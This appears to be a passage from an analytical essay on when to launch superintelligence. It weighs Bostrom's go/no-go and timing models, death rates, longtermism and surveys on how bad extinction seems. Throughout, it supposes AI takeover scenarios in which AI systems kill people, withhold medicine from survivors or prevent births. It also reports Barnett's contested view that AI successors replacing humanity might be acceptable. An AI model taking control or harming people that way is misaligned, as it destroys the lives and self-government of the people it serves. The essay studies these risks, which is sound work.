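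His example also suggests that superintelligence would take time to cure ageing, because it would still have to build factories and test treatments. Many people who are old today would die before it finished.

Another critic proposed that the money AI companies were spending, some $200 billion a year, go directly to longevity research, which received less than $10 billion. The participant who feared AI but accepted part of Barnett's argument doubted that this would work as well, because humanity has been bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither side estimated how many years of life the $200 billion would add.

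### What else people want

People alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers their well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. He cites no survey, but someone who wants to serve the interests of living people can't assume that they would want to take that risk.

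Concern for children and grandchildren may lower the risk people would accept. If successful superintelligence adds 20 years to each person's life, a 75-year-old with ten years left gains life expectancy at any risk of death below 67%. For a ten-year-old with 70 years left, the threshold is 22%. A grandmother who loves her grandson may therefore reject a gamble that would raise her own life expectancy. Bostrom replies that the grandson may also want his grandmother to live long enough to benefit, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out.

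That reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want the world to go on after they die. Bostrom agreed in the discussion of his paper that his calculations leave out this wish. He said that including it would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside for later and might never finish.

Häggström is angry that the paper adopts such a narrow perspective. He thinks it gives Bostrom a "deniability clause" that lets him publish an argument for haste and then disown it when challenged. Bostrom told other critics that he doesn't consider the perspective correct on its own. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible moral view and that it helps to study the parts separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist.

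One critic compared the view to that of someone who would kill others to stay alive. The comparison is unfair, because the view gives equal weight to everyone alive. But a calculation that counts only people's years of life can still misrepresent what they want.

### One gamble for everyone

Failed heart surgery kills one patient, whereas a superintelligence could kill everyone. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the thresholds. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason for the difference. People who care about others can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

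A reader of Bostrom's paper used this difference to attack the go/no-go model. The reader compared killing 97% of humanity for certain, so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years, with taking a 97% chance of killing everyone. Under the model, the two are equivalent because the expected number of deaths is the same. The reader thought that almost everyone would find the first option horrible, and that the second is worse because in the first the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

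Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are identical. He added that the first deal produces an extremely unequal outcome, which some people would object to even if everyone had the same chance of surviving. Both replies rely on something other than life expectancy. They may show that the gamble is better than the massacre, but they make it harder to defend the gamble on life expectancy alone.

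Part of the reader's argument doesn't depend on future people. Someone can refuse to kill 97% of humanity simply because those people have a claim not to die for the benefit of others. But the view that extinction is worse because nobody would have descendants gives some weight to the future, perhaps very little.

The patient also chooses to have the operation. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, but consent bears more on who may take the gamble than on whether it is a good one.

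### The choice between now and never

Humanity may do better to wait until researchers have made AI safer, just as Bostrom's patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. The go/no-go model assumes that waiting is not an option, so Bostrom goes on to models of timing. Even Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

Houlden adds a six-month pause to Jones's model, in which AI raises growth to 30% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases people lose slightly from the delay, because they wait longer for the benefits of growth. They gain only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as they get richer and either they discount the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by about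 3%. Houlden also calculated the ideal length of a pause, but later found a mistake in the code. With the mistake corrected, pausing is the better choice in some cases where it wasn't before.

We therefore can't use the thresholds of 97%, 33% and 15% to decide whether to launch superintelligence this year. If the risk of extinction is 20% now and would be 10% in five years, launching now gives people alive today a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as success adds more than ten years, but waiting five years could be better than either.

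## How long a delay is in the interest of people alive today?

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. For someone who counts only people alive today, the best time to launch it is when another year of waiting would lose as much life as it saves. Bostrom's timing model calculates when that is.

### When waiting stops paying

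As in the go/no-go choice, the model assumes a life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. Bostrom represents the 40 years as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The model adds the assumption that safety research lowers the risk of failure by a fixed proportion each year.

Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and humanity considers waiting a year. During that year 2.5% of people die. Each of them would have had an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years, so the average loss per person is 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years. The delay also gives people about one more year of ordinary life before the launch, which reduces the net loss to 27 years. Each percentage point by which research lowers the risk adds 14 years to the average person's expected life. A one-year delay therefore breaks even if it lowers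 the risk by 27/14, or about 1.9 percentage points.

We can write the same reasoning in symbols. Let *P* be the risk of a launch now, *r* the rate at which safety work cuts it, *m*<sub>0</sub> the yearly chance of dying before a launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly chance of dying after a successful one. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *P* > *m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *P*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>.

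The left side is how fast the risk is falling, and the right side is the break-even reduction. As the risk shrinks, a given proportional cut removes fewer percentage points, while the people who die waiting lose a better chance of a long life. The two sides become equal when

*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

and that is the time to launch. If the risk is already below this level, there is no reason to wait at all.

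If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 (a little over 0.10 because the fall is continuous). With *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400, the formula gives 18.6%. A starting risk of 20% takes about eight months to fall that far. So on Bostrom's figures, people alive today should accept a risk of nearly one in five rather than wait a full year. The wait is short because research initially removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year, only slightly more than the 1.9 needed to justify waiting.

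### The same choice for humanity's long run

Someone who mainly wants humanity to have a long future faces a similar choice, but pays a different price for delay. Individual deaths don't end humanity, because other people are born. Delay threatens the long run only if something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before superintelligence can protect it. Bostrom cites a simple model of this trade-off that Damon Binder published in 2021. If *h* is the yearly existential risk from other sources, and a successful launch ends that risk, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches when

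*P* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

Suppose *h*, the chance that other dangers destroy humanity in a given year, is 0.1%, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The formula then gives an acceptable risk of about 0.9%, which takes 29 years to reach. A year's delay has to remove only 0.08 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, compared with 1.9 under the rule for people alive today. Neither Bostrom nor Binder compares the two rules this way, and the comparison is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on *h*. If *h* were 1%, the wait would fall from 29 years to eight.

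There is also a lot of room between the two positions. One reader of Bostrom's paper rebuilt the model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Launching after eight months gives the average person 1,120 more years. Someone content with 1,008 could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. With a sacrifice of half their life expectancy, people would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried. (The reader also found a misprint in Bostrom's table. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14.)

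### How many people die each year?

The eight-month wait depends on 2.5% of people dying each year, but the real figure is about 0.75%. Bostrom writes in his introduction that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year.

The gap arises because the model assumes death is equally likely at every age. This gets the average of 40 remaining years right but puts too many deaths too early. In the model, 22% of people die within ten years, whereas about 7% would at the current death rate. The average matters for a choice between launching now and never launching, but a delay of a few years should be judged by how many people die during it.

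With *m*<sub>0</sub> at 0.75%, the acceptable risk falls from 18.6% to 6.0%, and the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Eleven years is slightly too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The rule still works with the death rate at the time of launch, since everyone who lives to see a successful launch gets the same long life. If that rate has reached about 0.9% by the mid-2030s, the best wait is between nine and ten years, and the acceptable risk is a little over 7%.

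We can check this by counting deaths. An immediate launch kills 20% of people on average. If humanity waits nine and a half years, about 8% of people die of ordinary causes and the launch then kills about 7% of the rest, for a total of 15%. At Bostrom's death rate, 21% would die during the wait alone, so waiting that long would be worse than launching at once.

The break-even for a one-year delay also falls, from 1.9 percentage points to 0.5. The average person now loses 0.0075 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 8.4 years from the delay and gains one back, a net loss of 7.4 years. Dividing that by 14 gives 0.5. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers, but this one determines whether the best delay in the model is months or a decade.

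Others have done this arithmetic starting from actual deaths. The forum post *guys i might be an e acc* (short for "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI sooner) uses 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people, which is 0.75%. It assumes that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. On those numbers, the pause leads to 600 million deaths and saves 400 million lives. In the terms used here, it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points a year but would need to lower it by 0.6, so it narrowly fails.

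Commenters pointed out that small changes to the inputs would reverse that result. The writer had estimated 3.2 billion total deaths without the pause and 3.4 billion with it, a difference of about 6%, and agreed that the inputs were too rough to settle the question. Another commenter objected to counting deaths at all. If everyone will die in a catastrophe either now or in ten years, the number of deaths is the same, but most people would want the ten years. Bostrom's model does include those years, but they add little compared with a possible 1,400 years of life.

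Lower death rates don't justify long delays when the risk is small. In a forum exchange, Barnett considered a ten-year pause that would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and estimated that 68 million people would die in each year of the pause. Over the decade, that is about 8% of the world's population, far more than the 1% the pause would save on average. Even if a pause removed the whole 2% risk, people alive today would gain only if it lasted less than about three years.

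In the earlier example, AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and a takeover kills half of humanity. Bostrom notes that *P* can stand for the expected share of people who die, which here is 5%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is just below the 6.0% threshold, so people alive today should not wait. But this assumes that the survivors of a takeover also get their 1,400 years. If the AI denies them the medicine, they lose nearly as much as the people who die, so the relevant risk is close to 10% and the best wait is four or five years.

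### How fast can research lower the risk?

A delay helps only if researchers can use it. The table shows how long to wait when the risk starts at 20%. The second-to-last column leaves out ageing, and the last column uses Binder's rule with a 0.1% yearly risk from other sources.

| Yearly fall in risk | People alive today, 2.5% die each year | People alive today, 0.75% die each year | Humanity's long-run survival |
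|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

When research progresses quickly, counting future people hardly changes how long to wait, because the best delay is short either way. When progress is very slow, people alive today gain too little from waiting to justify it, while a longtermist would wait for most of a century. If research achieves nothing, the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, which is why Häggström could complain that an immediate launch is sometimes the best option under the model even at a 95% risk of extinction.

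Nobody knows which row is right because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan fits a model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, an AI company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months, or cut it by about 94% a year. At that rate, if the risk started at 20%, it would be in the interest of people alive today to wait only about a year and a half.

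Gan also shows how much a regulator's success would depend on this number. Suppose a government promises to keep the danger below roughly 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. It can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. In Gan's model, the government has to commit before it knows how productive the research is.

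### Impatience, better lives and caution

The simple model counts every year of life equally. Bostrom tests several other ways of valuing years of life, and some affect the best length of delay as much as the death rate does.

If people discount the future by 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, which removes much of the reason to hurry. In the formula, the discount rate is added to the denominator, so the acceptable risk falls. But Bostrom also expects life after superintelligence to be better, not just longer, and people who discount the future want that better life sooner. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the two effects together shorten the wait. The next table again uses a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year. The first column gives Bostrom's results, and the second repeats the calculation with the current death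 rate.

| How people value their years | 2.5% die each year | 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 11 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 14 years |
| 3% discount, and life after launch is twice as good | no wait | 2.4 years |

The decade-long wait is therefore not a firm result either. A person who expects superintelligence to make life much better and wants those improvements soon has reason to accept a shorter delay, even at the true death rate, while someone who mainly wants to avoid dying early has reason to accept a longer one.

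Bostrom then accounts for people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. This raises the wait in the third row of his column from zero to 1.1 years. If the starting risk is 50%, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and people would still launch at a risk of about 21%. This caution therefore changes the timing more than the overall conclusion.

The best delay would be shorter if AI systems just short of superintelligence spread the means to make biological weapons or helped to start wars, because more people would die during the delay. Bostrom thinks such a rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall. But he agreed, in reply to readers, that people's interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach if they could somehow become safe both individually and collectively.

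### Pausing at the last moment

Safety research may progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then examine that system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress later slows again because the easiest improvements come first.

In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, for example from 20% to 10.5%. In this version, developers should not pause at all if the initial risk is 1%. The best pause is three and a half months if the risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. Developers should wait more than six years only if the risk is 80% or higher.

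This advice is less sensitive to the death rate than the earlier results. Once the risk is down to 10.5%, another year of research at the slower pace removes about 0.5 percentage points. If we count only years of life, that year has to remove 2.2 points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate and 0.6 at the current one, so the pause should end at either rate. The shortfall is small at the current rate, though, and people alive today would gain from a longer pause if research still cut the risk by 10% a year at that stage.

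Bostrom also asks how fast humanity should approach the point where it could launch superintelligence. He sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that humanity should reach that point quickly and then pause before launching. In one scenario, that point is five years away, and until then safety work lowers the risk by only 5% a year. If the risk is 20% or 50% today, people alive today would do best to skip the five years, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years.

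The first half of that advice, to hurry, depends heavily on the high death rate. If the starting risk is 50%, a 26% risk would remain after the late pause, and each extra year of early safety work would lower it by about 1.3 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, a year of work has to lower the risk by 1.8 points to be worth the wait, so hurrying is better. At the current death rate, 0.5 points would be enough, so hurrying makes people alive today worse off. If the starting risk is 20%, hurrying and not hurrying are almost equally good. These figures leave out any impatience for a better life, which would favour speed.

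The plan also relies on developers stopping when the time comes. If they race ahead and then can't pause because of competition, they have given up the early safety work and get nothing in return. In Gan's model, AI systems are also dangerous while companies are still developing them. Research during a late pause may be more productive, but it can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before the pause begins.

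### Launching when the tests say so

Unlike in the earlier models, the developers in Bostrom's most elaborate model don't know how dangerous the system is. They consider it equally likely that its initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a new test every time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, so they update their estimate of the risk after each result and launch once it is low enough.

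People alive today need a policy for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. In the version with fast early progress described above, they wait 1.4 years on average if the system's initial risk was really 1%, 2.7 years if it was 20%, and almost nine years if it was 99%. They wait over a year even in the 1% case because nobody knows at first that the risk is that low.

Tests can make developers more cautious or less. In one scenario they double the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers no longer hold back systems that look safe. People alive today gain in both cases, but the gain never exceeds 4% in Bostrom's results, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He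 adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the test results.

This weakens the case for fixing the length of a delay in advance. Someone who counts only people alive today could support a rule that forbids a launch until the estimated risk is below some level, such as the 6% or 7% derived above. The delay might then last a year if research went well, or a decade or more if it went badly.

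### The young and the old

People alive today have conflicting interests in when advanced AI is launched. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low yearly chance of dying that a successful launch is supposed to give everyone, so an immediate launch would not make them safer this year. A 75-year-old, however, may not live to see a later launch.

We can apply the timing rule to people of different ages. Suppose that the yearly chance of dying is 0.2% at age 40 and doubles every eight years after that, roughly as it does in rich countries. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, each person maximises their own life expectancy by waiting about this long:

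| Age today | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23 years |
| 30 | 18 years |
| 40 | 13 years |
| 60 | 4 years |
| 75 | none |

Half of the world's population is younger than about 31. If everyone voted for the launch date that gave them the longest expected life, most people would therefore vote for a longer delay than the nine or ten years that maximises the average expected life. The delay that maximises the average is shorter because most people who die during a delay are old, and on these assumptions a 75-year-old who dies just before a successful launch loses as many years as a 20-year-old who does.

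How long a delay is in someone's interest depends on their circumstances as well as their age. Bostrom thinks the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and the sick also have less time to wait. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even after he allows for their younger populations.

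Under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, the best launch date is earlier. If about 70 years make a full life, however, the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose decades they still need. Bostrom rejects this idea of a full life but acknowledges that it would make the best delay significantly longer.

The group of people alive changes during a delay. A rule that counts only the living can still allow a launch, because it sets a level of risk and the risk falls while people wait. This answers one reader's worry that each year's population would ask for the same delay again. Still, by the mid-2030s, millions of people who don't exist now will be alive, and most of them will have little reason to hurry. If they count by then, the best date moves back by roughly two years. Bostrom fears something similar in politics. If the people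 with influence are always those who are neither very old nor very sick, each new group of them may find reasons to postpone the launch again.

### Could AI successors carry on?

Longtermists accept much longer delays because they assume that a takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future. Barnett rejects this assumption. He argues that a utilitarian who counts all conscious beings equally has no reason to care whether the beings who settle the galaxy are human. He compares a takeover to generational change, in which everyone who runs the world eventually dies and is replaced. He thinks longtermists who would delay AI despite great harm to people alive today are showing a preference for their own species.

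His argument doesn't change how long people alive today should want to wait, since a takeover kills them whoever comes afterwards, but it does change how long longtermists should. Let *v* be the value of a future run by AI successors as a fraction of the value of a human one. Failure then loses only 1 − *v* of the future's value, and the acceptable risk in Binder's rule rises to *h* / ((1 − *v*)(*h* + *r*)). With the same figures as before, the wait falls from 29 years to 22 if *v* is 50%, and to seven if *v* is 90%. If *v* is above about 87%, longtermists should want to launch sooner than people alive today should.

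Several readers thought that Barnett had no grounds for a high *v*. One said that nobody knows whether AI systems would have moral value, and that calling the opposite view speciesist doesn't shift the burden of proof. Barnett replied that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation might be worth far more than a human one or far less. He also expects commercial pressure to produce AI agents with complex preferences of their own, and he thinks having preferences is enough to make a being matter morally.

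In another reply, a reader argued that children grow up with their parents' genes and culture and care about many of the same things, so people can expect the next generation to preserve much of what they value. An AI that had killed everyone would have far less in common with them. The reader added that people living now have obligations to the next generation that they can't simply transfer to machines. When shared values came up again in the thread, Barnett answered that future AI systems won't be arbitrary minds, because people will shape them through training.

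Barnett concedes that a utilitarian could make a consistent case for delay by arguing, for example, that the successors would not be conscious or that a misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. In the second case *v* could be negative, and a longtermist would wait even longer than 29 years. Barnett complains that people who call for delay seldom defend such claims. But they don't need to be certain of these claims to favor delay. A longtermist who thinks AI successors are equally likely to be as valuable as humans or worth nothing has a *v* of one half and should still be willing to wait 22 years.

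## Is caring about humanity's survival already longtermism?

Bostrom's calculations leave out the wish for humanity to continue after we die. Someone who feels nothing for people in the year 30,000 may still hate the thought of belonging to the last generation. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference from extinction is that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

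Longtermists usually explain why extinction would be bad by pointing to the vast number of good lives it would prevent. The deletion test removes that premise, but there are other explanations. To persuade someone who thinks only living people matter morally, an explanation must appeal to something those people have at stake.

### Projects that need successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks you to imagine that you will live a normal life span but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He expects that few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would never experience it. They would grieve for everyone they love who was still alive. Many would also lose interest in their own work. A cancer researcher might give up, because a cure could be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help patients only briefly. Scheffler thinks people would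 also lose interest in much political activism and institution-building, and that fewer would want children.

In Scheffler's second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no baby has been born for more than 25 years, but, unlike in his first scenario, everyone already alive can still live to old age. James describes a world of apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. He notes that nobody treats it as a global crisis that everyone now alive will soon be dead, but that an end to births would be one. In this respect, he concludes, the birth of strangers "matters more to us than our own survival".

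This argument passes the test. The unborn patients matter because the researcher's work depends on them, and the loss Scheffler describes falls on the researcher. Scheffler also doubts that people's reactions come from assigning enormous impersonal value to human existence.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react and that not everyone would react the same way. Perhaps the people in the novel despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler thinks that even people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start, but nobody can check this.

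A sudden AI catastrophe would also leave no time for despair. Scheffler can reply that people care about more than their own experiences, so the researcher's project fails even if she never learns that it has. A reader who thinks that only experiences can make a life go better or worse will count only her death as a loss to her, not the failure of her project.

The argument matters more if humanity ends slowly. Suppose AI systems took control, gave everyone a long and comfortable life, and prevented all further births. If we measured harm only in years of life lost, there would be none, but most living people would surely object. The philosopher Handfield likewise argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it.

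### Children and grandchildren

Children who already exist need no special argument, because the earlier calculations count their years of life in full. Their parents would also pay to protect them, but analysts can't simply add this concern to the total. Shulman and Thornley explain that people care about the costs others bear as well as the benefits they receive. A father who values his daughter's safety also minds the taxes she will pay for it, and if analysts include both, the two cancel out.

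Many grandchildren are alive too, but others are merely possible people. A 30-year-old who hopes for grandchildren has an interest now in a world where they can be born, and extinction would frustrate that hope. We can count the hope without bringing back the deleted premise, but we would need that premise to also count the grandchildren's own happy lives as a benefit.

Scheffler does not centre his argument on children, because people without them also want a connection to the future. Friends, pupils, nations and traditions can provide one. He writes that such ties make the future "more like a party one had to leave early".

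Concern for family can extend 140 years into the future. If a baby born in 2026 has a child at 30, and that child does the same, the grandchild will be born in 2086 and may live until 2166. At ten billion people per century, about 14 billion people would live during those 140 years. The cautious longtermist estimate of 100 trillion future people is about 7,000 times larger.

### Humanity as something to preserve

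The philosopher Johann Frick offers a reason to care about humanity's survival that doesn't depend on anyone's projects or family. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) first rejects the argument that humanity should survive because more happy lives make the world better. Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome objected that this neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy slightly harms the living but also adds many happy people. If adding them is neutral, in the sense that we can't rank a world with them against a world without them, then the whole policy may be neutral too, despite the real harm. Frick argues that we can accept this result and still hold a plausible version of the intuition. He only needs to show that extra lives are neutral in enough cases to undermine the argument from happy lives.

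Frick himself thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain it. Someone can want humanity to last without wanting as many humans as possible, just as someone who loves Welsh wants people to go on speaking it but has no reason to maximise the number of Welsh sentences.

Frick therefore does without the longtermist premise about lost lives, but he needs the premise that humanity's survival is valuable in itself. This premise implies that extinction is worse even where it is worse for nobody, so a strict person-affecting view excludes it too. Someone who counts only the interests of living people can include the value of humanity's survival only as something that many of them care about. Frick takes no position on how strong his reasons are or on exactly what they require people to do.

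It is also unclear what has to survive. In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that people often seem to mean more by "humanity" than all living humans, almost "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts". If the species is what matters, ten thousand people in a reserve run by AI would count as survival. If human culture matters, AI successors might preserve part of it. People who value human self-government would see both outcomes as failures.

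### If nobody is wronged by not being born

In an earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong, rather than merely regrettable: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues as a contractualist, testing principles by whether any individual could reasonably reject them, and concludes that only the last two reasons count.

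Both of these concern people who exist, so her account closely fits the deletion test. It also implies that how extinction happens matters. If everyone freely decided not to have children and lived contentedly to the end, it would be hard to find anyone with a complaint. If an AI takeover killed billions, every victim would have one. If AI prevented births against people's will, the survivors could complain of the trauma, including the despair that Scheffler describes.

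Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with the reasons that Finneron-Burns and Frick give against extinction. But they deny that this kind of contractualism has to ignore merely possible people, and argue that leaving them out needs further justification. If they are right, a voter can't dismiss longtermism just by adopting contractualism. The reasons against extinction based on death and trauma still hold, whether or not merely possible people also have claims.

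### Debts to the past

In *Existential risk*, Toby Ord (2020) lists the betrayal of our past as a reason for concern, alongside the loss of humanity's potential. People alive today inherited their languages, mathematics, medicine and institutions from earlier generations. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. A generation that carelessly ended humanity would end a line of descent that Ord puts at 10,000 generations. Ord also thinks we can judge a civilisation as a whole by its virtues and vices, and a civilisation that gambled with its own survival would be reckless.

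A debt to the dead doesn't depend on how many happy people might live later. But a calculation that counts only living people's interests leaves out the debt itself, and philosophers dispute whether the dead still have interests that anyone can harm. Living people may still feel bound by the debt, as someone may feel bound by a promise to a parent who has died.

Ord would call a person moved by Burke's partnership a longtermist. He uses the word broadly, for people who think their generation has special reason not to end humanity, whether they look to the past or to the future. In that sense, a strong enough concern for humanity's survival is already longtermism. Under the definition used here, the concern is longtermist only if it makes the long-run future a key moral priority. A person can care about humanity's survival without believing that the absence of 100 trillion happy lives would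 be an overwhelming loss.

### What citizens would pay

A government can take such concerns into account without deciding which philosopher is right. Shulman and Thornley adopt a proposal by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. Citizens have moral commitments, for instance to wild animals, foreigners or future generations, and are worse off when others disregard those commitments. Posner and Sunstein would measure that loss by how much citizens would pay to uphold the commitments, and include this amount in cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley call the amount altruistic willingness to pay.

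American officials have done something similar. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would be willing to pay to help those who do. A few pennies each would have been enough to justify the rule. In 1989 an appeals court struck down a government measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on knowing that a wilderness exists, even if they never visit it.

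Shulman and Thornley suppose that Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for goods that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. With 330 million Americans, this would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year, which they think could pay for extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Future people won't pay for what the present generation buys them, so concern for how they benefit isn't offset, as it usually would be, by concern for what they pay.

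The $5 a year is an assumption. If it were correct, and if people were equally willing to spend the money on AI safety, each American would contribute $50 over ten years. The $10 billion AI programme would cost each of them only $30, so they could fund it out of concern for the future even if it did nothing for them. But $5 from each American comes to $1.65 billion a year, less than 2% of the $100 billion a year that Jones suggests.

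This method counts what living people want, so it stays within the limits of the deletion test. A longtermist's willingness to pay is added to the total like anyone else's. If one American in a hundred would pay $500 a year and everyone else would pay nothing, the average is $5. The other 99 might resent the tax, as some people resent paying to protect a wilderness. Personal income also limits the total, since even someone who believes 100 trillion lives are at stake can't offer more than they have.

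### How bad do people think extinction is?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that they wanted to prevent extinction. The researchers also asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only 23% saw a greater difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second, which the researchers classed as finding extinction uniquely bad.

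The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is now. The share also rose when extinction involved less direct harm, or when the question was about an animal species. Most people seem to focus on the immediate deaths until something draws their attention elsewhere.

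We can estimate how much concern for the future these answers imply. If every death is equally bad, the first step adds deaths equal to 80% of humanity, and the step from 80% dead to 100% dead adds 20%. A person who thinks the second step is worse must therefore regard the end of humanity as an additional loss worse than the deaths of 60% of everyone alive. A loss of that size is serious, but it is tiny compared with a loss of 100 trillion lives, 12,500 times the present population.

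Most people gave the future less weight than this unless prompted. The 77% suggests that many people accept a mild version of the deleted premise when they think about it. Debts to ancestors don't explain why extinction should seem so much worse when future lives would be happier. Campaigners therefore shouldn't assume that voters who aren't longtermists give future people no weight. But answers that change this much with a short prompt are a poor basis for a precise figure.

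*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five newer studies with a total of 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In three samples, 66% to 70% said it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next 100 years, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and about a quarter said it would be neither. The American and Chinese results were very similar. Across the five studies, people considered preventing extinction a priority for society. These answers don't distinguish concern about the deaths from concern about the lost future, so they add little to the estimate of 60%. But given how many people answered "neither", a politician can't assume that voters see extinction as bad at all.

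### Limited concern and extreme demands

Shulman and Thornley reject the best-known longtermist argument as a guide for governments because it demands too much. A government that followed it might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and pay scientists large salaries to abandon even slightly risky research. It might fund this by cutting pensions, medical care and parks. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a minuscule reduction in risk can outweigh all these losses.

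Ord replied that many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without leading to such policies. Even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can accept limits on what a government may demand, just as someone who cares equally about foreigners can. Ord's own long-term target is to spend perhaps 1% of the world's yearly output on existential risks. Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments don't go too far, but objected that they don't determine how much risk reduction a government should require for each $1 billion it spends.

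We can give a rough answer by choosing a weight for the future. The table assumes a catastrophe that kills everyone, and compares the loss of humanity's future with the deaths of everyone alive. The middle column gives the cut in risk that would justify spending $100 billion a year for ten years, using Jones's value of $10 million per American life. The last column applies the same weights to Bostrom's timing model. It assumes that 0.75% of people die each year, that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that the existential risk from other sources is 0.1% a year.

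| Loss of humanity's future, compared with the deaths of everyone alive | Cut in risk that justifies the spending | Best wait before launching superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No additional loss | 1 in 3,400 | 11 years |
| 60% as bad | 1 in 5,400 | 15 years |
| Equally bad | 1 in 6,800 | 17 years |
| Ten times as bad | 1 in 37,000 | 26 years |
| 12,500 times as bad | 1 in 42 million | 29 years |

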